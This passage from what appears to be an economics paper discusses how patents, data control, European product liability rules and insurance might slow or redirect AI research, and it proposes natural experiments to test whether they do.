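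Patents could become a larger obstacle to AI research than they have been. Galasso and Schankerman found that patents block small firms in some fields, including computing, and AI products combine many separate techniques. Control over data and unpublished models is closer to what Celera had, and is probably a better place than patents to look for rights that would slow AI research.

### What evidence from AI could settle

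Economists could use the new European product liability rules to test whether liability slows innovation. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so the test would compare when consumer and business AI products are released, and how many, in Europe and the United States, before and after the rules take effect. If only consumer products in Europe start to arrive later or in smaller numbers, liability is a likely cause. Other European rules on AI and privacy would distort the comparison less if they delayed both kinds of product equally.

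Insurance offers another natural experiment. Business policies renew on different dates, so economists could compare firms that lost their cover for generative AI early with similar firms that lost it months later. For patents, researchers could repeat Sampat and Williams's method, comparing AI inventions assigned to lenient examiners with those assigned to strict ones and counting the later papers, software and products that build on them.

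None of these tests would show whether a rule slows research or redirects it unless laboratories also reported what their researchers and computers work on. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers might respond to a new liability rule by moving 100 of them from building larger models to testing, which redirects research, or by hiring 100 fewer people, which slows it. Outsiders would see a later release in either case.
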